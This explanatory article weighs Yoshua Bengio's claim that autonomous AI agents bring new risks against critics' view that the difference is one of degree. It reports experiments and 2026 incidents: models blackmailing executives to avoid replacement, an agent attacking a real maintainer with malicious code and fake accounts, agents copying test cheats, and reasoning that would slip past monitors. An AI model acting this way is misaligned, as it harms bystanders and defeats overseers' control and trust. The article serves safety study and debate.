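# Do autonomous AI agents bring new kinds of risk? Yoshua Bengio's argument, the evidence and the critics

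## What the International AI Safety Report and Yoshua Bengio say about agents

An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools or other systems, with little or no human oversight. A chat assistant answers one message at a time and leaves any action to the user. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, argues in his own name that agents are dangerous in ways that chat assistants are not. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose claim about agents differs somewhat from his. The report surveys the scientific evidence on advanced AI, and about thirty governments nominate its advisory panel.

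Take a fault on a company's website: the checkout page of an online shop rejects some customers' cards. An employee who uses a chat assistant describes the fault, pastes in an error message and gets back an explanation with a few lines of code. Nothing has happened to the shop yet. The employee decides whether the explanation makes sense, which other files to show the assistant, whether to try the code on a copy of the site first, and whether the result is good enough to publish. An employee who uses an agent gives it a login and one instruction, to fix the checkout. The agent reads the files, looks up the error on the web, changes the code, runs tests, changes the code again and publishes the new version. The employee has made one decision, at the start, about the task and the access that goes with it. The other decisions have gone, and with them the moments at which a person might have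 noticed that something was off. (An agent can stop and ask for approval, and each stop puts one decision back.)

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, as when a thief uses an agent to find weak points in the shop's website and copy card numbers. The International AI Safety Report calls this malicious use. Misalignment means that a system behaves as if it pursued goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an agent might make the error message go away by switching off the fraud check, which nobody at the shop wanted, even if the checkout now passes every test. Loss of control is much more extreme. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. An agent that had copied itself onto rented servers, where nobody could find or stop it, would qualify, but one that misbehaves until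 an employee cancels its login falls well short.

### Who writes the report, and for whom it speaks

Governments commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. An interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), followed in May 2024 with 75 contributors. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96. More than 100 experts guided the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which came out in February 2026. Civil society groups, AI companies and the panel of government nominees comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the text.

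The reports also follow a rule against making specific policy recommendations, so a sentence about agents in them is a judgement about evidence, not a call to restrict agents. It is also not necessarily the judgement of Bengio, who has overseen the work throughout as Chair. The disclaimer in the 2024 and 2025 editions reads that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair"; the 2026 edition softened this to "does not necessarily represent". The contributors to the first full edition wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major", so cautious wording may be a compromise between people who are alarmed and people who are not.

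### The wording on agents from 2024 to 2026

The highlights of the 2024 interim report's summary include loss of control but not agents. Bengio's team listed loss of control with large-scale labour market effects and AI-enabled hacking as a risk that could emerge, and added that researchers debate how likely it is. The team attributed much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will advance and what society will do to limit the danger.

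Eight months later, the 2025 International AI Safety Report included agents in its key findings because many companies were now investing in them. It defines an agent as a general-purpose AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adaptively perform tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all "with little to no human oversight". An agent might, for example, create files, take actions on the web or delegate tasks to other agents. The report lists agents first among six technical problems that make general-purpose AI hard to manage. It contrasts them with chatbots, which can write computer code but leave a person to run it, debug it and build it into a larger project. According to the report, agents "escalate risks by reducing human involvement and oversight". Reducing human involvement is also the main purpose of building an agent, since it makes the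 work faster and cheaper.

Most of the passage describes agents as adding to existing risks. Agents "may increase" or "elevate" risks, more delegation can bring more accidents, and agents can automate parts of the work behind scams, hacking and weapons development. A fraudster, for example, could already get help from a chat assistant, and an agent saves the fraudster labour.

The International AI Safety Report does, however, use the word "uniquely" for two risks from agents. It says agents can be "uniquely vulnerable" to attack, because an outsider can hijack one by leaving instructions where the agent will find them. The shop's agent runs this risk with every web page it opens while looking up its error message. The report also says agents could "uniquely contribute" to loss of control "if their capabilities advance significantly".

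The International AI Safety Report distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people hand decisions to systems that are too opaque or too fast to oversee, or simply stop checking systems they trust. In the active form, a system behaves in ways that undermine human control. This would require a system that had the necessary capabilities and used them, either because someone instructed it to or because it was misaligned. The report lists ten capabilities that researchers have proposed as relevant. The first is agent capabilities, which include acting autonomously, carrying out plans, delegating and using a wide variety of tools. Others include deception, persuasion, self-replication and offensive hacking. According to the report, there was no consensus on which combination would be enough, and the AI systems of the time were not capable of undermining human control,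 so the phrase "uniquely contribute" refers to systems that did not yet exist.

The 2025 edition includes two other points, less often quoted, that bear on the comparison between agents and chat assistants. Some researchers had found that chat systems which safely refuse a harmful request may still behave harmfully when used as agents, so good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of good behaviour in action. Others had argued that testing could never assure the safety of an advanced agent that makes long-term plans and can tell a test from the real world. These points deserve different weight because the first is an observation about existing models and the second is an argument about future ones.

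By February 2026 many more agents were in commercial use, and Bengio and colleagues now give them a prominent place in the section on reliability. They call the risks from agents "heightened" in the section's opening summary and "novel" in a later heading. Both times they explain that an agent acts directly on other systems, so people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does damage. This is a good argument for calling the risks heightened but a weaker one for calling them novel, since an employee can also break the shop's checkout by pasting in bad code from a chat assistant.

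The argument that agents bring new kinds of risk is stronger when several agents work together. Bengio and colleagues describe a literature review in which a lead agent splits up the question and gives each part to another agent. Errors can then pass from one agent to the next, and agents that share the same underlying model may fail in the same way. There may also be nobody to catch a mistake before it leads to another, as a person reading a chat assistant's answers can. Bengio and colleagues add that evidence of such failures outside the laboratory remains limited.

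The 2026 edition adds the environment in which people deploy a system to its factors in loss of control, alongside the system's capabilities and its propensity to use them. Bengio and colleagues break this environment down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. They give the example of a system with access to cloud computing, which has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Access and permissions vary in degree, however, and whoever deploys an agent decides how much of each it gets.

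The 2026 edition concluded that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", because agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In programming, they could reliably finish some tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The length of task they could manage had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models showed early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratory experiments, but not at a level that would enable loss of control.

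It is unclear how far this still holds, because the report uses evidence published before December 2025 and the incidents that now dominate the debate came in the middle of 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still presented the February edition, the second major instalment, as the current one when it updated its page *International AI safety report 2026* on 1 June 2026, a month before the best known of the incidents. The sentence about immediate risk should therefore be read as a judgement made before those incidents.

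### What Bengio says in his own name

Bengio has been blunter outside the report. In April 2025, three months after the report's first full edition, he said in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that he would speak about agents, "a hot thing, and why it's dangerous". He proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, a system designed to predict without pursuing goals. He told the World Summit AI conference that non-agentic systems should eventually serve as guardrails for developing safe agents, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of "catastrophic risks" of agentic AI*.

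His remarks about the 2026 report kept closer to its text and concerned how far the risk of misuse had grown. Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit that February, he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* that language models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. He added that AI was still advancing much faster than efforts to manage its risks, which left the matter with policymakers.

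Bengio's tone changed in September 2026. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), an essay published by TIME on the 9th, he called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. The news agency AFP interviewed him the following week, and The Korea Times published the interview as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In it, he named autonomous action by agents as the central threat, after OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its agents breached the software platform Hugging Face in July. He spoke of agents that could get past any company's security or persuade people to act against the common interest. He called the destruction of humanity "an extreme", but said that a shutdown of the banking system would also be very serious.

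On 23 September his address to the UN Security Council appeared on his website as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He began by telling the Council that in recent months AI agents from leading companies had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions". He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Concentration of power does not depend much on autonomy, because people can use any sufficiently powerful AI to gain an advantage over others. The report's writers are not allowed to recommend policies, but in the speech Bengio called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, a duty to report incidents, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.

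Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" seven months after an edition of the International AI Safety Report that he chaired had found no immediate risk of losing control. The two statements differ partly because the summer's incidents happened in between, and partly because of how the report defines loss of control. If a breach ends and the company responsible can investigate and disclose it, control has lapsed and been regained, which falls short of the report's definition. The word "preview" in the TIME essay is consistent with that distinction, but the headline of the AFP interview is not.

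### Three claims inside "inflection point"

Calling agents an "inflection point" in the risk from AI is a poor summary of this material because it combines claims that need different evidence. The phrase does not appear in the 2025 passage on agents, the 2026 sections on reliability and loss of control, or the Security Council speech. The closest wording is TIME's "turning point".

The most modest claim is that agents increase risks that already existed. Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report mostly make this claim. Researchers could test it by measuring how much labour an agent saves a criminal, or how often an unsupervised agent breaks something that a supervised one would not.

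The stronger claim, that agents create new kinds of risk, requires a harm that a chat assistant could not cause however capable it became. Misuse hardly fits, since a patient criminal can carry out by hand what a chat assistant writes. Hijacking and errors that spread through a team of agents fit better. Bengio cares most about loss of control, but only its active form fits, because people can drift into the passive form by trusting a chat assistant's advice and ceasing to check it. Even the active form is not a clear case, because persuasion is among the ten capabilities that the 2025 report lists, and a chat assistant that could talk people into acting for it would not need tools of its own.

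Neither claim implies that the change comes abruptly at a particular level of autonomy. The International AI Safety Report names no such level in either full edition, and the growth it describes in what agents can do is fast but steady. Bengio also describes a gradual change in his post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* of 11 September 2026, where he writes that misaligned behaviour "could keep growing in severity" along with capabilities unless developers rethink how they train the most advanced models.

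A sudden change is still possible. Bengio and his 2025 co-authors mention possible leaps in capability that would leave society unprepared. Active loss of control also requires several abilities at once, so the danger could stay close to nil while most of them improve, then rise quickly once a system gains the last one. Developers might not anticipate that rise if their models can recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues concede that capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well, and that even with an agreed threshold, it would be hard to tell when a system had crossed it.

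## Why autonomy might change the risk, and why critics see only a difference of degree

Bengio set out his reasoning most fully in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors argue that current training methods can leave an AI system with goals nobody intended. They also argue that staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, and that a more capable system is better at finding ways to do both. They are mainly concerned with future systems that match or surpass people at nearly everything. Their argument does not require such a system to be conscious or to wish people harm.

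### How training can produce unintended goals

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The system tries things and receives a numerical score, called a reward, for each attempt. The training program then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward comes from people or from software that imitates their judgement, and it only approximates what the developers want. Bengio and colleagues imagine an AI whose goal is to make deadly diseases less common. It could reduce cases to zero by killing everything alive. The developers could not rule out every such solution in advance, because the list of forbidden actions would be too long for anyone to write. Researchers call this problem goal misspecification.

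Even a reward that exactly matches the developers' intention can produce the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that usually lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Testing can miss it because the fault appears only when circumstances change.

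Greater capability can make a badly chosen goal more harmful. Bengio and colleagues retell an apocryphal story about a nail factory that made vast quantities of tiny, useless nails when its quota was for the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when the quota changed to weight. Aiming at a measure often helps at first and then stops helping, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A gradual increase in how thoroughly a system searches for high rewards could therefore improve its behaviour up to some point and worsen it beyond that, although nothing in the argument indicates where that point is.

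The most extreme possibility in the paper is reward tampering. The reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an agent that could change the number would no longer need to do the task. The authors compare this to training a bear cub with fish, which the grown bear can simply take. Under assumptions they call mild, tampering is the best strategy for an agent that maximises reward over the long term, and the agent would then have to stop people from switching it off. But training may never produce the best strategy. The agent in the video game, for example, learned a crude habit of running to the end of the level. The authors accept that an agent which had never tampered during training would need to understand computing and machine learning very well to work out that tampering would increase its reward. They expect developers to give agents that understanding, because AI companies want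 systems that can do AI research.

Unintended goals can also come from imitation. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next word in text written mostly by people with their own goals. A prompt can then lead the model to write like a particular kind of person, including someone who would lie or resist being replaced. Even if the model is only continuing the text as that person would, the harm is no smaller when software turns the text into actions. Imitation also doesn't limit a system to human ability, because the system draws on the writing of millions of people and many copies of it can work at once.

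In a September 2026 post, Bengio applied this account to real agents and offered hypotheses about why they had misbehaved that summer. He distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning that follow the imitation stage: one rewards private reasoning that leads to a correct answer, another rewards completing tasks with tools, and alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of. Approval is a vague goal, and a system can gain it by flattering the raters or hiding things from them. After training, the system keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Larger models with longer training are better at finding ways to get them, so Bengio suggests anticipating what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. That advice works best for a system with a few stable goals, but by his account the goals come from several sources and some are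 never explicit, which should make the behaviour harder to predict.

### Why almost any goal makes survival useful

An instrumental goal is a goal worth pursuing because it helps achieve almost any other goal. Suppose the online shop tells its agent to keep the checkout working. The agent cannot do this once it is shut down, so staying in operation serves the task even though nobody asked for it. Wider access to the shop's systems would also help. Bengio and colleagues worry most about self-preservation, because a system that acts to prevent its own shutdown conflicts with the people in charge of it, whatever its original task was.

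A system weaker than its operators would do best to cooperate, or to appear to. It might then turn against them once it was strong enough to win an open conflict, which researchers call a treacherous turn. This is the paper's clearest account of how a gradual cause could have an abrupt effect, because capability would rise steadily while behaviour looked good until the odds changed. The paper predicts that any bargain between people and such a system would break down at the same point, since deals between rivals last when neither can be sure of winning. A predator also has a reason not to wipe out its prey, because it needs the prey for food. But the paper argues that AI is more like an invasive species than a predator, because companies design it to do what people already do.

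All of this assumes that the agent's goal lasts long enough for survival to matter. An agent whose task ends when the checkout works again gains little from still running next week. The authors agree that developers could reduce the danger by limiting how far ahead a system plans or by confining its knowledge to one field. They doubt that developers will keep to such limits, because competition between companies and countries favours systems that can do more on their own.

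### The three components of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency, the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals, into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. In their account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

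A model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed by this definition. Developers usually make it goal-directed through later training. A user can also do this by writing goals into each prompt that a scaffold sends to the model. A scaffold is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions.

Bengio and his coauthors claim that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI relies on this claim. Yet they also call each component "a matter of degree", and they restrict two of them in Scientist AI because they do not trust a single restriction to be complete. Bengio and his critics therefore agree that agency is graded, but disagree about whether a gradual increase in agency can cause a sudden change in risk.

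A chat assistant has intelligence, and training on human approval has given it some goal-directedness. It has few affordances apart from its influence on the person reading. If the shop puts the same model in a scaffold and gives it a login, its affordances grow enormously, while its intelligence and goal-directedness may barely change. In theory, this is a difference of degree. A defender of Bengio could answer that the login supplies the one component the assistant largely lacked.

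### A task of fifty steps

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that an agent completes a task in 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a harmful action. The chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If a reviewer checks every step and catches nine in ten harmful actions, the chance that one gets through falls to 0.1% per step and about 5% for the task.

Bengio could point out that removing the reviewer makes harm eight times as likely, even though the model is the same. His critics could point out that the risk in this example changes gradually, depending on the number of steps and the share of harmful actions a reviewer catches. Without a reviewer, the chance of harm is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. Over 50 steps, a reviewer who catches only half of the harmful actions lowers the chance to 22%.

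Requiring a person to approve every action also destroys most of the benefit of automation, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. A reviewer who has stopped reading catches nothing, so the risk goes back to 39% even though a person still approves every action.

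The steps may not be independent. An agent might instead have the wrong goal in one task in a hundred and act harmfully at every step of that task. Each step would still have a 1% chance of being harmful, but only 1% of tasks would involve any harm, and each of those would contain 50 harmful actions. Testers would see fewer failed tasks, but the failures would be much worse. A reviewer who catches nine in ten ordinary mistakes could also miss nearly every action that the agent has disguised, which is the case that concerns Bengio. On the other hand, a reviewer who stops the task after catching the first harmful action lowers the figure to about 4%, and one with little time can concentrate on the few steps that nobody could undo.

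Similar arithmetic can also turn gradual improvement in an agent into something close to a jump in risk. If a harmful plan works only when ten separate steps all succeed, and each succeeds half the time, the plan works about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it works about one time in three, and at 99% about nine times in ten. This pattern matters to the case made by Bengio and colleagues because they expect any plan for taking control from people to be long and complex. But defenders can also make the plan require more steps. With twenty steps at 90% each, it works only about one time in eight.

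### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment. It also cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can support regulation. The law can therefore set a threshold for autonomy even if autonomy is a matter of degree.

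In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) grade agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the shop's employee is an operator and directs everything the agent does. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. At the middle level, the agent leads and consults the employee about preferences. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky action, and an observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals" at the approver level. An employee who clicks "yes" without reading is in practice an observer, even if the agent is documented as approver-level.

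*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks agents by how much the model decides within a program. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, the company whose platform OpenAI's agents breached in 2026. At the lowest level, the program merely prints the model's output. As the levels rise, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written, then which tool to use and how, then whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The authors conclude that risk rises as people give up control. A wrong output may lead to the wrong tool at one level and to a cascade of errors at the next. They oppose only full autonomy, and think agents that leave some control to people offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

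Their dividing line is hard to place. Their table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include the agent that repaired the shop's checkout. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to a copy of the website might not count. Researchers using other classifications disagree about whether any system has reached the top level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, includes the statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues had already placed two research systems at their top level, "observer".

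Bengio could accept these scales and still find them incomplete, because they measure how much control people have handed over but not what the system is aiming at. An agent with a misaligned goal and modest freedom might be more dangerous than a freer agent without such a goal. The scales also don't show whether risk rises evenly, since the steps between levels numbered one to five need not be equal. Mitchell and colleagues base their conclusion on research literature, product descriptions and news reports, and do not compare accident rates at different levels.

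Some critics object to the vocabulary itself. Mitchell and colleagues note that philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs and desires, which AI systems are not known to have. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a sharper criticism in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* (2026). She calls talk of autonomy or intent "a convenient framing" that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for poor engineering while advertising powerful models. Bengio answers both points in his September post. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand for a mechanism, as people do when they say that a plant seeks sunlight, and he holds developers accountable for how they have chosen to train these systems. Khlaaf's criticism still applies to companies that describe an escape without describing the security measures that were meant to prevent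 it.

### The "normal technology" view

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to Bengio's account. They expect AI to become far more capable, but they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They argue that people decide how much power to grant it. In their May 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence, *AGI is not a milestone*, they therefore reject the idea of a critical point beyond which humanity could no longer stay in control.

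They accept the modest claim that more autonomy brings more risk. They describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from start to finish, and say that doing so makes systems harder to understand and control. They disagree with Bengio about whether people will notice the risk in time and hold back.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary caution will expose dangerous systems early. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone had asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible", its developers would withdraw it long before anyone gave it an important job. Bengio answers with the treacherous turn, in which a system conceals its goals and so passes those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that defenders can examine a system's internal workings and use AI to help. Bengio and colleagues object that these methods can reveal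 deception but cannot prove that there is none, and that developers who remove the deception they detect may be selecting for deception they can't detect. Both points are plausible, and the outcome depends on whether detection improves faster than concealment.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the protection lies outside the model. Companies can give an agent only the access it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they write that controlling AI without aligning it does not "even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster change, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Bengio and colleagues compare such controls to a cage built around the bear cub when nobody has seen how strong the adult will be. They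 add that people have defeated every safety mechanism tried on AI so far, but the evidence they cite concerns prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider training a brittle protection, which is why they prefer to withhold access. A prompt cannot give an agent a login it doesn't have. The stronger reply is that useful agents need a lot of access. Bengio and colleagues observe that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job over the internet.

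The two camps also disagree about the effects of competition. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, where Waymo's cautious approach succeeded and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. Bengio and colleagues expect commercial and military rivalry to reward autonomy at the expense of safety. The driving example is encouraging, but it comes from an industry where a crash is easy to trace to a car and regulators can revoke a company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media, where harm is hard to trace, went worse, and they exclude military AI from their analysis.

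They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero, though research might make this clear. Bengio and colleagues agree that the probability is unknown, but conclude that developers should not run the experiment when the worst outcome is extinction.

The normal technology view is less reassuring about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. They expect a rough transition for poorly defended places such as schools and hospitals, and would rather strengthen those defences than restrict model releases.

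Both sides qualify their positions on sudden change. Bengio and colleagues write that there may be no definite moment when AI becomes general, only "a steady increase in risks" as dangerous capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI that could improve itself without limit could bring some discontinuities, and in their later guide they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve this. Bengio and colleagues fear the same development because it could leave only a short time between AI systems that pose moderate risks and far more powerful ones that pose severe risks.

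## What experiments and real incidents show

Bengio and his critics disagree about whether ordinary testing would expose a dangerous agent in time. By late 2026 they had much more evidence to argue from, including controlled experiments and disclosures by several companies that agents had attacked real computer systems. Researchers can isolate a cause in an experiment by changing one thing at a time, but the setting is artificial. Reports of real incidents rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

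Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a well-known early experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. The researchers had written the story so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid replacement. In another version, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The experiment showed that a model could act against its operators to protect itself, but not how often this would happen in an office where the model had other ways to avoid replacement.

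### The same model, asked and acting

An accident led to a more direct comparison of talking and acting. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had switched on internet access, as it normally did at the time, and switched off the safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports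 no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) examined whether the evidence available to the model justified this claim. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the agent continue, with simulated responses so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

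After the researchers added about four of the 16 relevant facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. That is alarming, but the explicit prohibition was much more effective than the facts from which Mythos 5 should have inferred it.

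Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued attacking in circumstances where they answered that the attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question, since only three models clearly attacked in circumstances where they answered that the maintainer was real. These results count preparing an attack as continuing it.

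This is strong evidence that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its actions, because the model and the information were the same in both conditions. Someone who had only questioned the six models would have been reassured. A fairly ordinary explanation is that a question about harm prompts the model to consider it, which an agent working on a task may otherwise never do. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A developer might therefore narrow the gap between answers and actions by making an agent answer a question about harm before each risky step.

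That remedy would work less well with Mythos 5, whose answers often contained bad arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was fake. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. Bengio's account of reward-seeking would predict much the same, but the researchers lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm it.

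Such reasoning also weakens monitoring, one of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring software would probably have missed a similar incident, because the agent's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

### How much depends on the model

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

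| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason the model gave when it did not proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
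| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |

All eight models had much the same freedom, so autonomy alone cannot explain why the rate of attempted attacks ranged from zero to 60%. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but the reasons it gave (last column) were mostly practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attempted one. That could help explain why the rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models.

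The fall among Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 looks like better training, but it could also be better detection of tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and later Claude models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem, because it wrote in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated and so might act differently on a real network. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

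In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. An agent that breaks rules during a difficult hacking exercise may behave well in other work, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend beyond cybersecurity.

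### Cheating that spreads between agents

The case that agents bring a new kind of risk looked strongest for teams, where an error can pass from one agent to the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them copies of one small OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructions that forbade any trick to get past it. The agent could honestly fail the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

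Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, but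 the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Teammates were only part of the reason agents cheated. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Copying does not require autonomy either, since two small open models copied accepted cheats even though they had no tools and gave a single reply, much like a chat assistant. But a chat assistant sees a bad example only if someone puts it in the conversation, while agents that share their work can pass one on to hundreds of others without a person noticing. This supports the claim of a new kind of risk, at least for teams, although Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems.

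The differences between models again point to training. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had an accepted cheat in view. This doesn't support a general ranking of companies, because, as Vaid notes, Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Training also isn't the only factor, since a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of the older model GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86% with no change in its training or its freedom to act. The results fit Bengio's division of agency into components better than a simple scale of autonomy, because training shapes what a system aims at, its surroundings can bring out a bad aim, and its access determines how much damage follows.

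Better training can even go together with greater risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called an earlier model, Mythos Preview, its best-aligned to date but said it also likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who can lead climbers to more dangerous places than a novice could.

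### The breach of Hugging Face

The closest real event to Vaid's networks is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

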